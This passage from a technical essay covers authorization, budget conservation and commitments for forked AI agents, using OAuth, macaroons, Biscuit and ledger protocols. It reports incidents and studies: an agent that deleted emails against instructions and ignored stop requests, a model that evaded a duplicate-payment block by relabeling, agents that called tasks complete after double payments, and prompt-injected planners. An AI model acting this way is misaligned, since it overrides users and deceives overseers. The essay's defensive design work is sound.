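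Nothing in B's log affects the result. But if A and B run under the same account and from the same file, they may match the same rule and get the same ID. The standard allows this because one workload can have several running instances that all do the same task. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, uses a similar definition. Sharing an ID makes sense for twenty identical web servers, but A and B will soon be doing different things, so the firm should run them under different accounts and register each one.

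Live forks cause another difficulty. Many workload credentials come with a private key, and the process has to prove that it has the key each time it uses the credential. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Credentials*, make this a requirement. It stops a thief who has intercepted only the credential, but a fork that copies a program's memory can copy the key as well. B could then pass as A until the credential expires. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* recommends short lifetimes as the answer to stolen keys, and they would help equally here. SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default and its signed tokens five minutes, according to Identra's *What is SPIFFE?*

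### Token exchange

An ID shows which agent is asking, but not what it may do. In OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to an account, an authorization server issues tokens that other services accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can use one token to get another.

The program running B sends the server two tokens. The subject token identifies the party B is acting for, here the firm, and the actor token identifies B. The request can also specify the service B wants to use and the permissions it needs. If the server's policy allows the request, it returns a new token. Suppose B then starts a subagent, C, to sort attachments, and C gets its own token in the same way. The main contents might be:

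```
{
  "sub": "firm",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-C",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-B" }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" claim identifies the firm as the token's subject. The "act" claim identifies C as the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies B as the previous actor. If the request contains no actor token, the result is impersonation. The new token then identifies only the firm, and within the token's limits the mail service can't distinguish C from the firm.

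Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are listed for information only, and that a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. So a mail service that distrusts B can't refuse C just because B appears in C's token. If the firm wants to refuse C for that reason, it has to do so at the authorization server, when C asks for a token.

The nested claim also cannot show that one agent is a copy of another. If A's and B's tokens both listed P as an earlier actor, a reader would conclude that P had delegated work to A and B. A firm retiring P could instead issue both tokens directly on its own behalf and record the fork separately.

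A subject token can contain a "may_act" claim, which identifies who may act for the subject. If the firm's token names only A, the server can refuse B, but it has to verify which agent is asking. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server doesn't authenticate the programs making requests, anyone with a leaked token can exchange it for others. A fork with a copy of P's token could do the same.

Revoking P's token may also come too late to stop B, because an exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If B exchanges P's token at 12:01 and the firm revokes it at 12:05, B's new token may keep working until it expires. A server can revoke the new token too, but the standard doesn't require it to.

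### Restrictions that a holder can't remove

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server for every new credential. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The holder adds restrictions, called caveats, and passes on the restricted token.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash function, HMAC, which turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. The same key and text always give the same code, but nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and issues P a macaroon with a random identifier N. Its signature is

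s₀ = HMAC(K, N).

P's software can now make a narrower token for a subagent, C, by using each signature as the key for the next:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = orders")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

C receives N, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When C presents the token, the mail service starts from K, recomputes all three signatures and checks that the last one equals s₂. It then checks that C is asking to read something in the orders folder.

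If C deletes "operation = read" from the token, the service will check for the signature s₁. C can't compute s₁ from s₂, so the service will reject the token. But C can add a third restriction by computing HMAC(s₂, "time < 17:00") and give the result to a subagent of its own.

This works only if the new agent has never had the broader token. A parent can give an ordinary subagent the narrow token and nothing else, but a fork may have copied P's files, including s₀, and can then use P's original macaroon. For A and B, the firm would have to keep P's macaroon somewhere that forking doesn't copy, or have the mail service cancel it.

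Any service that checks a macaroon also needs K. In *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), Clever Cloud objects that distributing K to many services is dangerous, because anyone who steals it can create a token with any powers they like. Clever Cloud therefore developed Biscuit, which uses public-key signatures, made with a private key and checked with a matching public key.

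A Biscuit token consists of blocks. The issuer writes the token's rights in the first block, creates a new pair of keys, and signs the block and the new public key with its own private key. It puts the new private key in the token. To narrow the token's rights, a holder adds a block of restrictions, signs it with that private key, and replaces the key with a new one. Later holders can add blocks but can't remove or rewrite existing ones, because they don't have the earlier private keys. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check all the signatures.

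In an example from Biscuit's specification, a token's first block lets the holder read file1 and file2 and write file1. The second block restricts the token to reading, and the third restricts it to file1. A request to read file2 meets the second block's restriction but not the third's, so the service refuses it. A holder can't get around this by adding a block that grants a new right, because by default the service's own checks ignore rights from any block but the first.

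Biscuit also lets a holder "seal" a token so that nobody can narrow it further. A firm might do this to stop B from passing on its access, but Bucci and colleagues argue that such limits backfire. B could still give a subagent its whole credential, or make the subagent's requests itself. Either way, the service's records would show only B.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also use its own permissions to do something for somebody who doesn't have them. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. In Bucci and colleagues' example, Alice can read a log file but not write to it. A compiler service runs with Bob's permissions, which include writing to the log. Alice asks the service to compile her program and save the output as "log.txt". Bob's permissions allow the service to write to that file, so it overwrites the log and destroys the billing records in it.

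A supplier could do something similar to P by emailing a request for "the other quotes, for comparison". P has access to the quotes and can send mail, so only the model's judgment would stop P from sending them.

Forks may be especially prone to using their permissions on each other's behalf. Suppose a firm lets fork B send mail but restricts fork A to reading it, and A asks B to send a message. B has good reason to trust an agent with the same history, so it probably sends the message with its own token, which gives A back the ability that the firm took away.

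Bucci and colleagues trace the problem to separating the name of a resource from the permission to use it. If A had to attach its own token to the request, and B used that token instead of its own, the mail service would refuse to send the message. When B acts on its own authority, it can first narrow its token to the one file or folder the task concerns. Neither measure resolves what to do about the supplier, who has no token to attach. B has to answer outsiders on the firm's authority, and the firm can only limit what B has access to while answering them.

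The model also shouldn't choose the token alone, since a persuasive email could lead it to use the wrong one. On an IETF mailing list, Bu (2026) suggests separating the component that uses credentials from the part of the agent that plans in natural language. Even if an attacker misleads the planner with instructions hidden in a message, the credential component still applies its own, narrower rules.

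### Checking centrally or narrowing offline

An authorization server that issues every token can keep a list of them, refuse a request and stop renewing B's access. The load needn't be large, since 200 subagents that each renewed a token every five minutes would make 40 requests a minute. Relying on the server is the bigger problem, because if it fails, every agent loses access within five minutes and no new one can start.

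With offline narrowing, P can give a subagent a restricted token immediately, even when the server is down. But the issuer has no record of which subagent holds which token. It can cancel P's original macaroon, along with every token made from it, but it may not have enough information to cancel just one of those tokens.

Biscuit makes it possible to cancel one branch. Each block's signature also serves as a revocation identifier. If A and B have separate blocks in their tokens, a service can refuse any token that contains B's block. This stops B and any subagents it has given tokens to, while A's token still works. But somebody has to save the identifier when making B's token and later send it to every service that might receive the token. According to an old readme for Biscuit's software library, tokens can expire on their own, but revoking one requires information kept elsewhere.

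Short token lifetimes avoid the need for a list, but B keeps its access until the token expires. Five minutes might be acceptable for reading mail but far too long for payments.

Macaroons offer a compromise called a third-party caveat. P's software could add a restriction that the firm's approval service must confirm B is still authorized. The restriction includes a new secret key in two encrypted forms, one for the approval service and one for the mail service. The approval service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which might be valid for only a minute, and B presents both macaroons to the mail service. To stop B, the firm tells the approval service to stop issuing confirmations for B. The two services never need to contact each other. B must keep returning to the approval service, though, so a firm might require confirmation for sending mail and payments but not for reading.

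Madden (2024) points out that macaroons have no formal standard, which may deter some organizations, but they can work with OAuth. When a service checks a macaroon with the authorization server, the server's response can reflect restrictions that holders have added, such as an earlier expiry time. An agent could then restrict a token without contacting the server, which would still check each use.

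### Agent standards in late 2026

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposes treating agents as workloads and combining existing standards instead of inventing new ones. Six people at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta wrote the draft. It uses SPIFFE-style identifiers, OAuth for permissions, and the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which services can use to notify each other of security events. Every agent must have exactly one identifier and credentials that expire.

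The draft also prohibits giving the language model access to any credentials, mainly because an attacker might trick the model into revealing them. The rule would help with forks too. If P's model never sees the mailbox token, the token shouldn't appear in the conversation, so copying the conversation won't copy it.

The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 the group's own version had replaced the original. The new version is still a draft, and an undated overview by API Evangelist found that none of the group's documents had yet become a published standard.

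Requiring one identifier per agent leaves open whether A and B are one agent or two, since a workload can have several instances. *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) allows one agent identity to have several instances, provided that each can be traced to the same responsible human. Under its rules, copying may reproduce authority the human has already granted but "must not create new authority", and revoking one step in a chain of delegation cancels all later steps. The draft is one person's proposal, defines no protocol, and was due to expire in October 2026.

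Other drafts try to fill gaps in token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain, and proposes six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would give the "act" claim a consistent form across different kinds of token. The problem is larger when agents work across companies. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) says that existing mechanisms assume a single organization's systems and only a few steps of delegation.

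Much of the software that agents connect to lags behind these proposals. An analysis of over 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, found that 53% relied on static API keys, which are long-lived secret strings, and only 8.5% used OAuth (cited in IAMDevBox, 2026). These figures don't measure how much unnecessary access forks inherit, but a fork that copies a static key gets everything the key allows, and an agent can't narrow the key before passing it on. A firm that depends on such a server could keep the key outside its agents, as Anthropic's vault does with tokens, and have a proxy apply separate limits to A and B.

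## Dividing budgets and permissions so that copying does not multiply them

At noon P has 60 of its 100 units left. Under a rule like L3M's, which only stops a copy from getting a wider grant than its source, A and B could each get a limit of 60 and spend 120 between them.

The rule fails because it compares each fork with P but never adds the forks together. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the same example with larger numbers. An agent is allowed to spend 100 units and run in one place. It produces two successors that are each acceptable alone, but together they can spend 200 units and run in two places. To stay within the limit, the firm has to divide the remaining budget between the forks, for example by giving A 35 units and B 25.

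The arithmetic is easy, but P may still be spending while the firm divides its budget, the computer may crash halfway through, and A and B may later fork again. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol that keeps the total fixed in all these cases.

### A ledger outside the agents

The protocol records budgets and permissions in a ledger that the agents can't edit. A broker, which is a program between the agents and services such as the bank, checks every protected action against the ledger before letting it through. A can spend only what the ledger shows, even if its own log shows 60 units left.

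The ledger tracks generations. A generation is one version of an agent, from its activation until its retirement. Its identifier is computed from its code and settings, its parent, its earlier ancestors and a serial number that the ledger never reuses. A and B therefore get different identifiers even if they are otherwise identical.

P's fork would go like this:

1. The firm's software sends the ledger a full description of both A and B, including their budgets and permissions. Each also needs an approval from somebody who isn't under the same control as whoever proposed the copy.
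2. The ledger confirms that P is active and that nobody has revoked P or one of its ancestors.
3. It subtracts P's recorded spending from P's original grant, which leaves 100 − 40 = 60.
4. It checks A and B together. Their budgets must add up to no more than 60, and no permission may appear on both lists.
5. It retires P and activates A and B.

The ledger does all of this in one transaction, so a crash leaves either P active with its 60 units or P retired and both forks active. If P spends 10 units just before the transaction, only 50 remain, and the ledger rejects a fork with budgets of 35 and 25. If P tries to spend just after the transaction, the broker rejects the payment. Had the firm activated the forks first and retired P in a separate step, a crash in between could have left all three able to spend.

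### The conservation condition

Let G be the budget the firm granted P, d the amount P has spent, and b_A and b_B the forks' budgets. The ledger allows the fork only if

b_A + b_B ≤ G − d.

The forks' budgets must not add up to more than P had left. Here they total 35 + 25 = 60, exactly what P had left, but the firm could also hand out less.

Another condition has to hold at all times. If c is everything that P and its descendants have ever spent, and b_g is the current balance of each active generation g, then

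c + Σ b_g ≤ G.

Right after the fork, the sum is 40 + 35 + 25 = 100. If A spends 10, c rises to 50 and A's balance falls to 25, so the sum is still 100. Retiring an agent removes its balance from the sum but leaves its spending in c, so the firm can't recover spent money by replacing the agent that spent it.

Zhu and Wang prove that the total stays within G however many times the agents fork. Spending only moves units from a balance into c. A fork replaces one balance with several whose sum is no larger, and the retired parent can never be reactivated to spend its old balance. Since neither step can raise the total, no sequence of them can. If A later forks, its copies share whatever is left of A's 35, and B's 25 is unaffected.

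Permissions are harder to divide than money. In Zhu and Wang's software, only one active generation can hold a given permission, so if A may place orders, B may not. The firm could instead define narrower permissions, such as one for ordering paper and another for ordering packaging. The general model also allows a permission to have a fixed number of holders, but the software doesn't implement this. Exclusive permissions make sense for placing orders but seem needlessly strict for reading a price list, which uses nothing up. A firm would probably not make reading the list a protected action.

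### Combined permissions

Dividing permissions doesn't help if the forks can combine them. Suppose fork A may read customer files, fork B may email outside companies, and neither may send customer files outside the firm. A could pass the contents of a file to B, which could then email them to a supplier.

Zhu and Wang deal with this by defining each permission as a complete action, including its data, destination and purpose. B might have permission to email order details to suppliers. Gaining A's permission to read customer files wouldn't allow B to email those files, so the broker would block the attempt.

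This works only if the broker can tell that the text in B's email came from a customer file, as Zhu and Wang assume it can. That is probably their hardest assumption to satisfy, since A could summarize the file in its own words. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes another safeguard, a limit on how far a session may combine different domains. Software outside the agents tracks both the limit and the session's earlier actions, and the limit can only tighten as one agent delegates to another.

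### Revoking a whole lineage

Suppose the firm discovers the misdirected customer file at three o'clock and decides to revoke all authority that came from P. By then A has forked too, and one of its copies, A2, is running on a computer that has lost its connection, so A2 can't receive a cancellation notice.

Revocation works even if the notice doesn't arrive. The ledger records every generation's full ancestry, and revoking P adds it to a permanent list of revoked ancestors. The broker rejects any new action by a generation with an ancestor on that list. When A2 reconnects and tries to buy something, the broker finds P in A2's ancestry and rejects the purchase.

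Retiring P is different from revoking it. When P retires at noon, it loses its own authority, but A and B keep theirs. In Eisenach and colleagues' L3M, by contrast, retiring an agent also retires every agent below it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) allows for disconnected tasks that keep working after a revocation, so it records the longest acceptable delay for each delegation.

If the firm decides that B should continue after all, it has to make sure that no agent in the family is still active and then issue a new grant that doesn't derive from P's. It can't just delete P from B's ancestry. The new grant starts with no spending recorded against it, so the firm would need to account for the earlier spending when it sets the amount.

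### Restoring an old copy

Now suppose A malfunctions, and the firm restores a copy of P saved at nine that morning, when P had spent only 10 units. The restored log shows 90 left. Software that relied on the log would let the agent spend money that is already gone. Restored agents can also repeat actions. In *ACRFence* (2026), all ten trials with a restore produced duplicate actions, while none of the ten trials without one did.

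In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the restored copy is a new generation with a new serial number, even if it has the same code as the old P. It replaces A, can have at most what A has left, and needs new approvals because the old ones name a different generation.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 32 cases and decided in advance that the ledger should allow 14 and refuse 18. In 24 cases, somebody changed one part of an agent, such as its code, model or memory policy. The change kept the agent's powers the same, narrowed them, widened them or weakened the controls on it. The other eight cases included sibling forks, a revoked ancestor, a rollback and an agent that tried to approve itself. Each case ran twice, once with direct calls to the ledger and once with messages, and the ledger made the expected decision all 64 times.

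A separate program then rebuilt the decisions from the records and accepted all 64. To test this checker, Zhu and Wang made 28 altered records, for example by leaving out an ancestor, and recalculated the checksums so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 28. They also killed the process at 16 points while it was saving a handover from one agent to its successor. It recovered to the complete earlier state 12 times and to the complete later state four times.

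A simplified rule that checked each successor separately got nearly as many cases right, 29 of 32, but one of its three mistakes let siblings copy a budget. A firm that never forks its agents might not notice the difference between the two rules.

Zhu and Wang also connected the ledger to one agent from each of two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents can produce modified versions of themselves. The ledger ran outside both systems. In both tests, the new version could act after the handover and the old one could not.

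The tests show that the software follows its designers' rules in cases the designers chose. The tests used scripted commands, so no agent was looking for a way around the broker. When two successors competed, the tests ran their commands one after another in various orders, but never at the same time. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends a command. A firm would have to add that check, perhaps by giving each fork separate credentials.

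### Where the guarantee stops

The proofs assume that every protected action goes through the broker. A payment password in P's files would let B pay without the ledger recording the payment, so the firm would have to keep the password in a vault outside the agents.

The protocol also requires P to retire, which is awkward for a firm that wants P to keep working alongside its copy. The firm could give the continuing process a new identity and treat it as one of the two children. Alternatively, P could keep part of its budget, as Zhu and Wang propose in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026). In their design, the ledger subtracts the child's share from the parent's balance in the same transaction that creates the child. This subtraction prevents double spending even though the parent stays active. Retiring P has the separate benefit of cancelling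 an old identity that both forks might otherwise use.

The first protocol doesn't cover merging, because it allows each generation only one parent. Giving a merged agent A's balance plus B's can count some units twice. Suppose A has transferred 10 units to B, but an outdated record still shows A with 35. Adding B's new balance of 35 gives 70, although only 60 units exist. The second protocol avoids this by treating every unit as a separate item with one owner. It joins two budgets only if both records are current and no unit appears in both. When Zhu and Wang removed these checks from a small model, four units became eight.

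The second paper also deals with payments whose outcome is unknown. Suppose A sends a payment of 20 units and gets no reply. After a few minutes, the firm's software treats the payment as failed and gives the 20 units to B. B spends its 45 units and A spends its remaining 15. Then A's payment goes through, bringing the forks' total spending to 80 units.

Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because a failed payment and a delayed reply look the same to the sender. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the 20 units charged to A until the payment service either confirms the payment or proves that it didn't happen and can no longer happen. If the service can't do either, the money may stay frozen permanently. A prototype that followed this rule passed all ten test schedules, most of which involved killing a process partway through. The tests didn't cover transfers between separate stores or merged budgets.

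### Other systems for trees of agents

Several other projects apply the same rule to agents and their subagents. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, require that the budgets an agent delegates add up to no more than its own, and found no violations in their delegation test. All eight popular agent frameworks they compared could limit an agent's running time and number of steps, but none had a rule for conserving budgets across delegation. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts what the parent itself uses, checks the whole plan before the first model call, and counts retries against the same budget.

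Checking the sum isn't enough if two agents can spend at the same moment. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, including eleven in which subagents read the same remaining balance and each began spending before the other's spending was recorded. When Khan reproduced this race, a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. Three safer versions, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent.

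Khan's own solution uses the programming language Rust. A program can move or split a budget, but code that tries to copy one won't compile. This protects against programmers' mistakes but wouldn't stop a live fork, which copies the memory of a program that is already running, including its budget.

### When one fork runs short

A fixed division can leave money with a fork that doesn't need it. If B finds a good offer for 30 units but has only 25, it can't accept, even if A has no plans for its 35. Cautious accounting makes shortages more likely. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what a model call turns out to cost, so a fork may have to refuse work because much of its budget is temporarily reserved.

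The firm could let the forks transfer money to each other. In Zhu and Wang's second protocol, the ledger first removes 10 units from A's balance and marks them as in transit. Neither fork can spend them during this time. B can use them once its side accepts the transfer. If B is unreachable, the units may be stuck.

Another option is to keep one shared budget. *FactGate* (2026) limits how much data a family of agents may see and counts every descendant's use against that limit in a shared ledger, so adding descendants doesn't raise the limit. If A and B shared P's 60 units this way, either could accept the 30-unit offer. But A could also spend the whole budget on less important purchases, and neither could buy anything while the ledger was offline.

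*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) also uses a shared account, but for risk. Agents can explore freely in a sandbox, and the system deducts from the account only when an agent is about to do something irreversible. This would suit a firm that forks P to compare suppliers and expects only one fork to buy.

Zhu and Wang prove that no system can avoid the tradeoff between sharing and working offline. Suppose one unit is left, A and B lose contact with each other and the ledger, and the firm wants either of them to be able to spend the unit. If only one fork receives a request, it must approve it. If both receive requests, each has the same information as if it alone had been asked, so both approve and they spend two units. The only way to prevent this is to decide beforehand which fork may spend the unit, or to make both wait until they reconnect.

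The firm could combine the two approaches by giving A and B 20 units each for offline use and keeping 20 in a shared account. It would also have to make sure that whichever fork pays the supplier has access to 30 units, which B didn't have under the original division of 35 and 25.

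## Deciding which fork must keep a promise

Only A has enough money to pay the supplier the 30 units P promised, but that alone doesn't make the payment A's job. The firm could move money between the forks or pay the supplier itself. It has to decide who owes the 30 units and which program will send them.

### What a commitment consists of

Computer scientists who study groups of software agents have a formal way to describe promises. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as

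C(x, y, G, p),

where x is the debtor, y is the creditor, and p is the result that x owes y. G is the group whose rules apply to them and which settles their disputes. The slides for a later course, Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, use a form that separates the condition that triggers the debt from the result owed. In that form, P's promise is

C(P, supplier, the goods have arrived, the supplier has received 30).

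Once the goods arrive, P owes the 30 unconditionally.

Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Create | Sets up the commitment |
| Discharge | Satisfies it, because the debtor has brought about the result |
| Cancel | Revokes it, as far as the group's rules allow |
| Release | Lets the debtor off, by decision of the creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Replaces the debtor with another agent |
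| Assign | Replaces the creditor with another agent |

Singh also requires agents to judge the result by what has happened in the world, not by what an agent believes. If A pays the supplier, the debt is settled, even if B's log still shows it as open. If A's log wrongly records a payment, the firm's side still owes the money.

None of the six operations turns one debtor into two. Delegation replaces one debtor with another, and under Singh's later version the original debtor remains ultimately responsible, which doesn't help the supplier if the firm retired P at noon. Singh's treatment of groups fits forking better, because a named group counts as an agent and keeps its identity when its members change. The firm could therefore record "the forks of P" as the debtor, but it would still have to decide which fork pays.

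### Who could owe the 30

The firm has roughly these options:

| Who owes it | What the supplier should get | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One named fork | 30 from that fork | Nothing, if the fork stops and no other agent takes over |
| Both forks jointly | 30 in total, from either | 60 if both pay at once, or a delay if each waits for the other |
| Each fork, for its share | 15 from each | Only 15, if one fork fails |
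| Each fork, in full | 60 | The firm pays twice for one delivery |
| The firm | 30 | 60 or nothing, if the firm doesn't say which agent pays |
| Nobody | Nothing | The supplier has delivered goods for free |

Naming one fork is simple, but the supplier made its deal with P and may object to a replacement. AB Support's *Agent Lifecycle Protocol* (2026), one company's proposal for managing long-running agents, addresses this for an agent that retires in favor of a successor by letting the other party to an agreement accept the successor, object, or ask for new terms. The proposal covers forks less fully. Its example of a fork record has fields for the memory, configuration and reputation that the copy inherits, but none for promises. It assumes that the parent carries on unchanged, in which case the parent can keep its promises.

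Commercial law has rules for debts with several debtors. *Plurality of Obligors*, by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organization that drafts model rules for contracts, defines two arrangements. If the debtors are jointly and severally liable, each owes the whole debt. If their obligations are separate, each owes only its own share, so each fork would owe 15, not 30. The supplier could get 60 only if forking had created a second promise, which the supplier never bargained for.

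Under joint and several liability, the supplier can demand payment from either fork until it has received the full 30 units, according to the UNIDROIT rule quoted in Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. The rules presume this kind of liability when several debtors owe the same obligation, and joint debtors share the cost equally unless circumstances indicate otherwise (Unilex). If A pays everything, B therefore owes A half. For two programs spending one firm's money, that would just mean moving 15 units from B's budget to A's. Joint liability protects the supplier well if one fork fails, but it doesn't require either fork to pay first.

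The firm was probably the debtor from the start, since P was buying on its behalf and with its money. If so, forking P changes the debt no more than hiring a second buyer would. Treating the firm as the debtor seems the best default, because the supplier doesn't need to know that the fork happened. The firm still has to choose which program sends the payment.

If the promise were allowed to lapse, the firm could escape a debt by copying its agent. In Singh's terms this is a cancellation, which the group's rules may forbid. AB Support's proposal rules it out with the principle that "no obligation may be orphaned by a lifecycle transition".

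### One act of copying under three sets of rules

In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulated a small economy to show that copying an agent doesn't determine who owes what. Sixteen providers could plan routes, and the simulation made one exact copy of each provider's planning skill. Eight requesters posted 64 route-planning tasks, with the payment for each set aside in advance. There were four slots of computing capacity, so only four tasks could run at once.

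Gurney and Morstatter ran the same scenario under three sets of rules:

| What the copy counts as | Participants at the end | Who owes the work | Who gets the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent supplier | 40 | The supplier that takes the task | That supplier |
| Extra capacity under license | 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts | The temporary worker | The owner of the skill |
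| A successor of the original provider | 40, including 16 successors | The original and its copy, who share one duty per task | Whichever of them does the task |

The agents completed all 64 tasks under each set of rules. They found the same routes at the same times, so nobody could tell from the work alone which rules applied.

The successor rule resembles joint liability. If the rule applied to P, then A and B would share the promise of 30, and a payment by either would discharge it for both. But a successor in the simulation inherits its source's standing commitment without its balance, and the supplier gains little from being owed 30 by a fork that has no money.

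The simulation never tests this problem, because the providers start with empty accounts and every task succeeds. A checking program confirmed that the event log followed each set of rules, so the rules are clear enough for a computer to run. But the simulation doesn't show what happens if both forks attempt the same duty, or if each leaves it to the other. Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that it provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism. They also looked for an existing institution that matched the successor rule, in areas such as licensing, agency and the division of companies, but found only ones that resembled parts of it.

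### A register and one named performer

Whoever owes the money, the firm can avoid much of the confusion by keeping a register of open promises outside its agents' contexts. The entry for the supplier might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The firm |
| Creditor | The supplier |
| Condition | The goods have arrived |
| Owed | 30 units |
| Performer | A |
| Backup | B, once the firm reassigns the task |
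| Payment key | promise-17 |
| Status | Open |

The software that handles payments can check this entry and refuse to let B pay, whatever B's model concludes from its log.

The register would also have helped the firm divide P's budget, because 30 of the remaining 60 units were already promised to the supplier. Setting those aside would have left only 30 units to divide between A and B for new purchases.

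However, somebody has to write the entry, and that is much easier when P makes the promise than at the time of the fork, when it would mean searching P's emails. If P's model writes the entries, it may leave out a promise that was phrased as a friendly sentence in an email. Having the harness check outgoing messages might catch more promises, but would probably also record some that P never made.

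Suppose A stops working on the day the goods arrive, and the firm wants B to take over. A may have sent the payment just before it stopped. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system for running agents by deliberately causing failures like this. The system records each action before sending the request, and after a failure it checks with the receiving service to find out what happened. Without its records, the system recovered less often and lost track of some actions that had taken effect. When only the check with the service was removed, uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain. The firm's register therefore needs a "payment started" status, and B should wait until the bank has confirmed what happened to A's payment.

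### Keys that make a repeated payment harmless

The bank might not give a clear answer, or A and B might both pay despite the register. An idempotency key protects against paying twice in either case. The key is a label the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns the same result for any later request with that key. It also compares the details of the requests, so if A pays 30 and B then uses the same key to pay 32, Stripe returns an error instead of making a second payment.

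Keys are especially useful when a payment is slow. In the earlier budgeting example, the firm could safely resend the payment instead of freezing the 20 units. If the original arrives later, the service treats it as a repeat.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services that charged cards, sent mail and did other office tasks. When a reply was lost but the agent could immediately check whether its request had worked, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way and checking revealed nothing, they repeated it in 56% of runs. Offering keys for every action reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task complete,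 so the firm can't rely on A or B to tell it about a double payment.

Keys work only if both attempts use the same one, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) emphasizes. Models don't always reuse the key. The duplicate payments in *ACRFence* happened because the restored agent generated a new reference number for a payment it had already sent. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, asked a small model to label its own actions while it recovered from errors in its code. In the version where the researchers had labeled the earlier actions themselves, the software caught three repeats, but each time the model got around the block by choosing a new label. This was a pilot with one model and 17 cases, and Li's stronger models did better. Forks make reusing keys harder because A has no record of a key that B creates after noon.

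The firm could have its software compute the key from the payment's content, such as "supplier, 30 units". Trofimov and Novikov checked how this would have worked in 30 cases where an agent's recovery had done harm. The method would have recognized every harmful action as a repeat in 14 to 18 of those cases. But in 30 cases, most of which involved no harm, it would also have flagged actions that the task required. If the firm buys two identical batches from the supplier, a content-based key could block the second payment.

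It is therefore better to create the key when P makes the promise and store it in the register. Both forks then have the same key for the old promise. They need different keys for new orders, or the supplier may discard a genuine order as a duplicate, as in the earlier comparison with Unix.

The register is still needed alongside a key, because the key identifies the payment but doesn't show whether B has permission to make it. Keys can also expire. Stripe may delete one after 24 hours and would then treat a later request with that key as new. If A pays on Monday and B finds the invoice on Thursday, only the register's "paid" status would prevent a second payment.

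### When a fork loses the record

A and B both start with P's full log. When the log outgrows a fork's context window, the harness typically replaces the log in that window with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The summary may leave out the promise, or the firm's note that A is the one who will pay.

Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, lost part of an inbox this way in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". In Yue's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails and ignored messages telling it to stop, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw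 wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent afterwards offered to save the request as a permanent rule.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox task and a similar instruction 100 times. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. In wider tests, summaries preserved only 17% of such instructions on average. Extracting the instructions separately and adding them to the summary preserved over 90%.

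Newer models do better, but they tend to lose the same kinds of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of users' requirements. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 37% of those about what not to do or touch. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average and the tenth about two, because each summary was based on the one before.

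None of these experiments involved promises to outsiders. The instruction "Pay the supplier 30" might survive summarization fairly well because it describes work still to be done, but "Don't pay the supplier, because A will" looks much more like the instructions that were lost. If B's summary keeps the debt but drops the note about A, B will probably try to pay.

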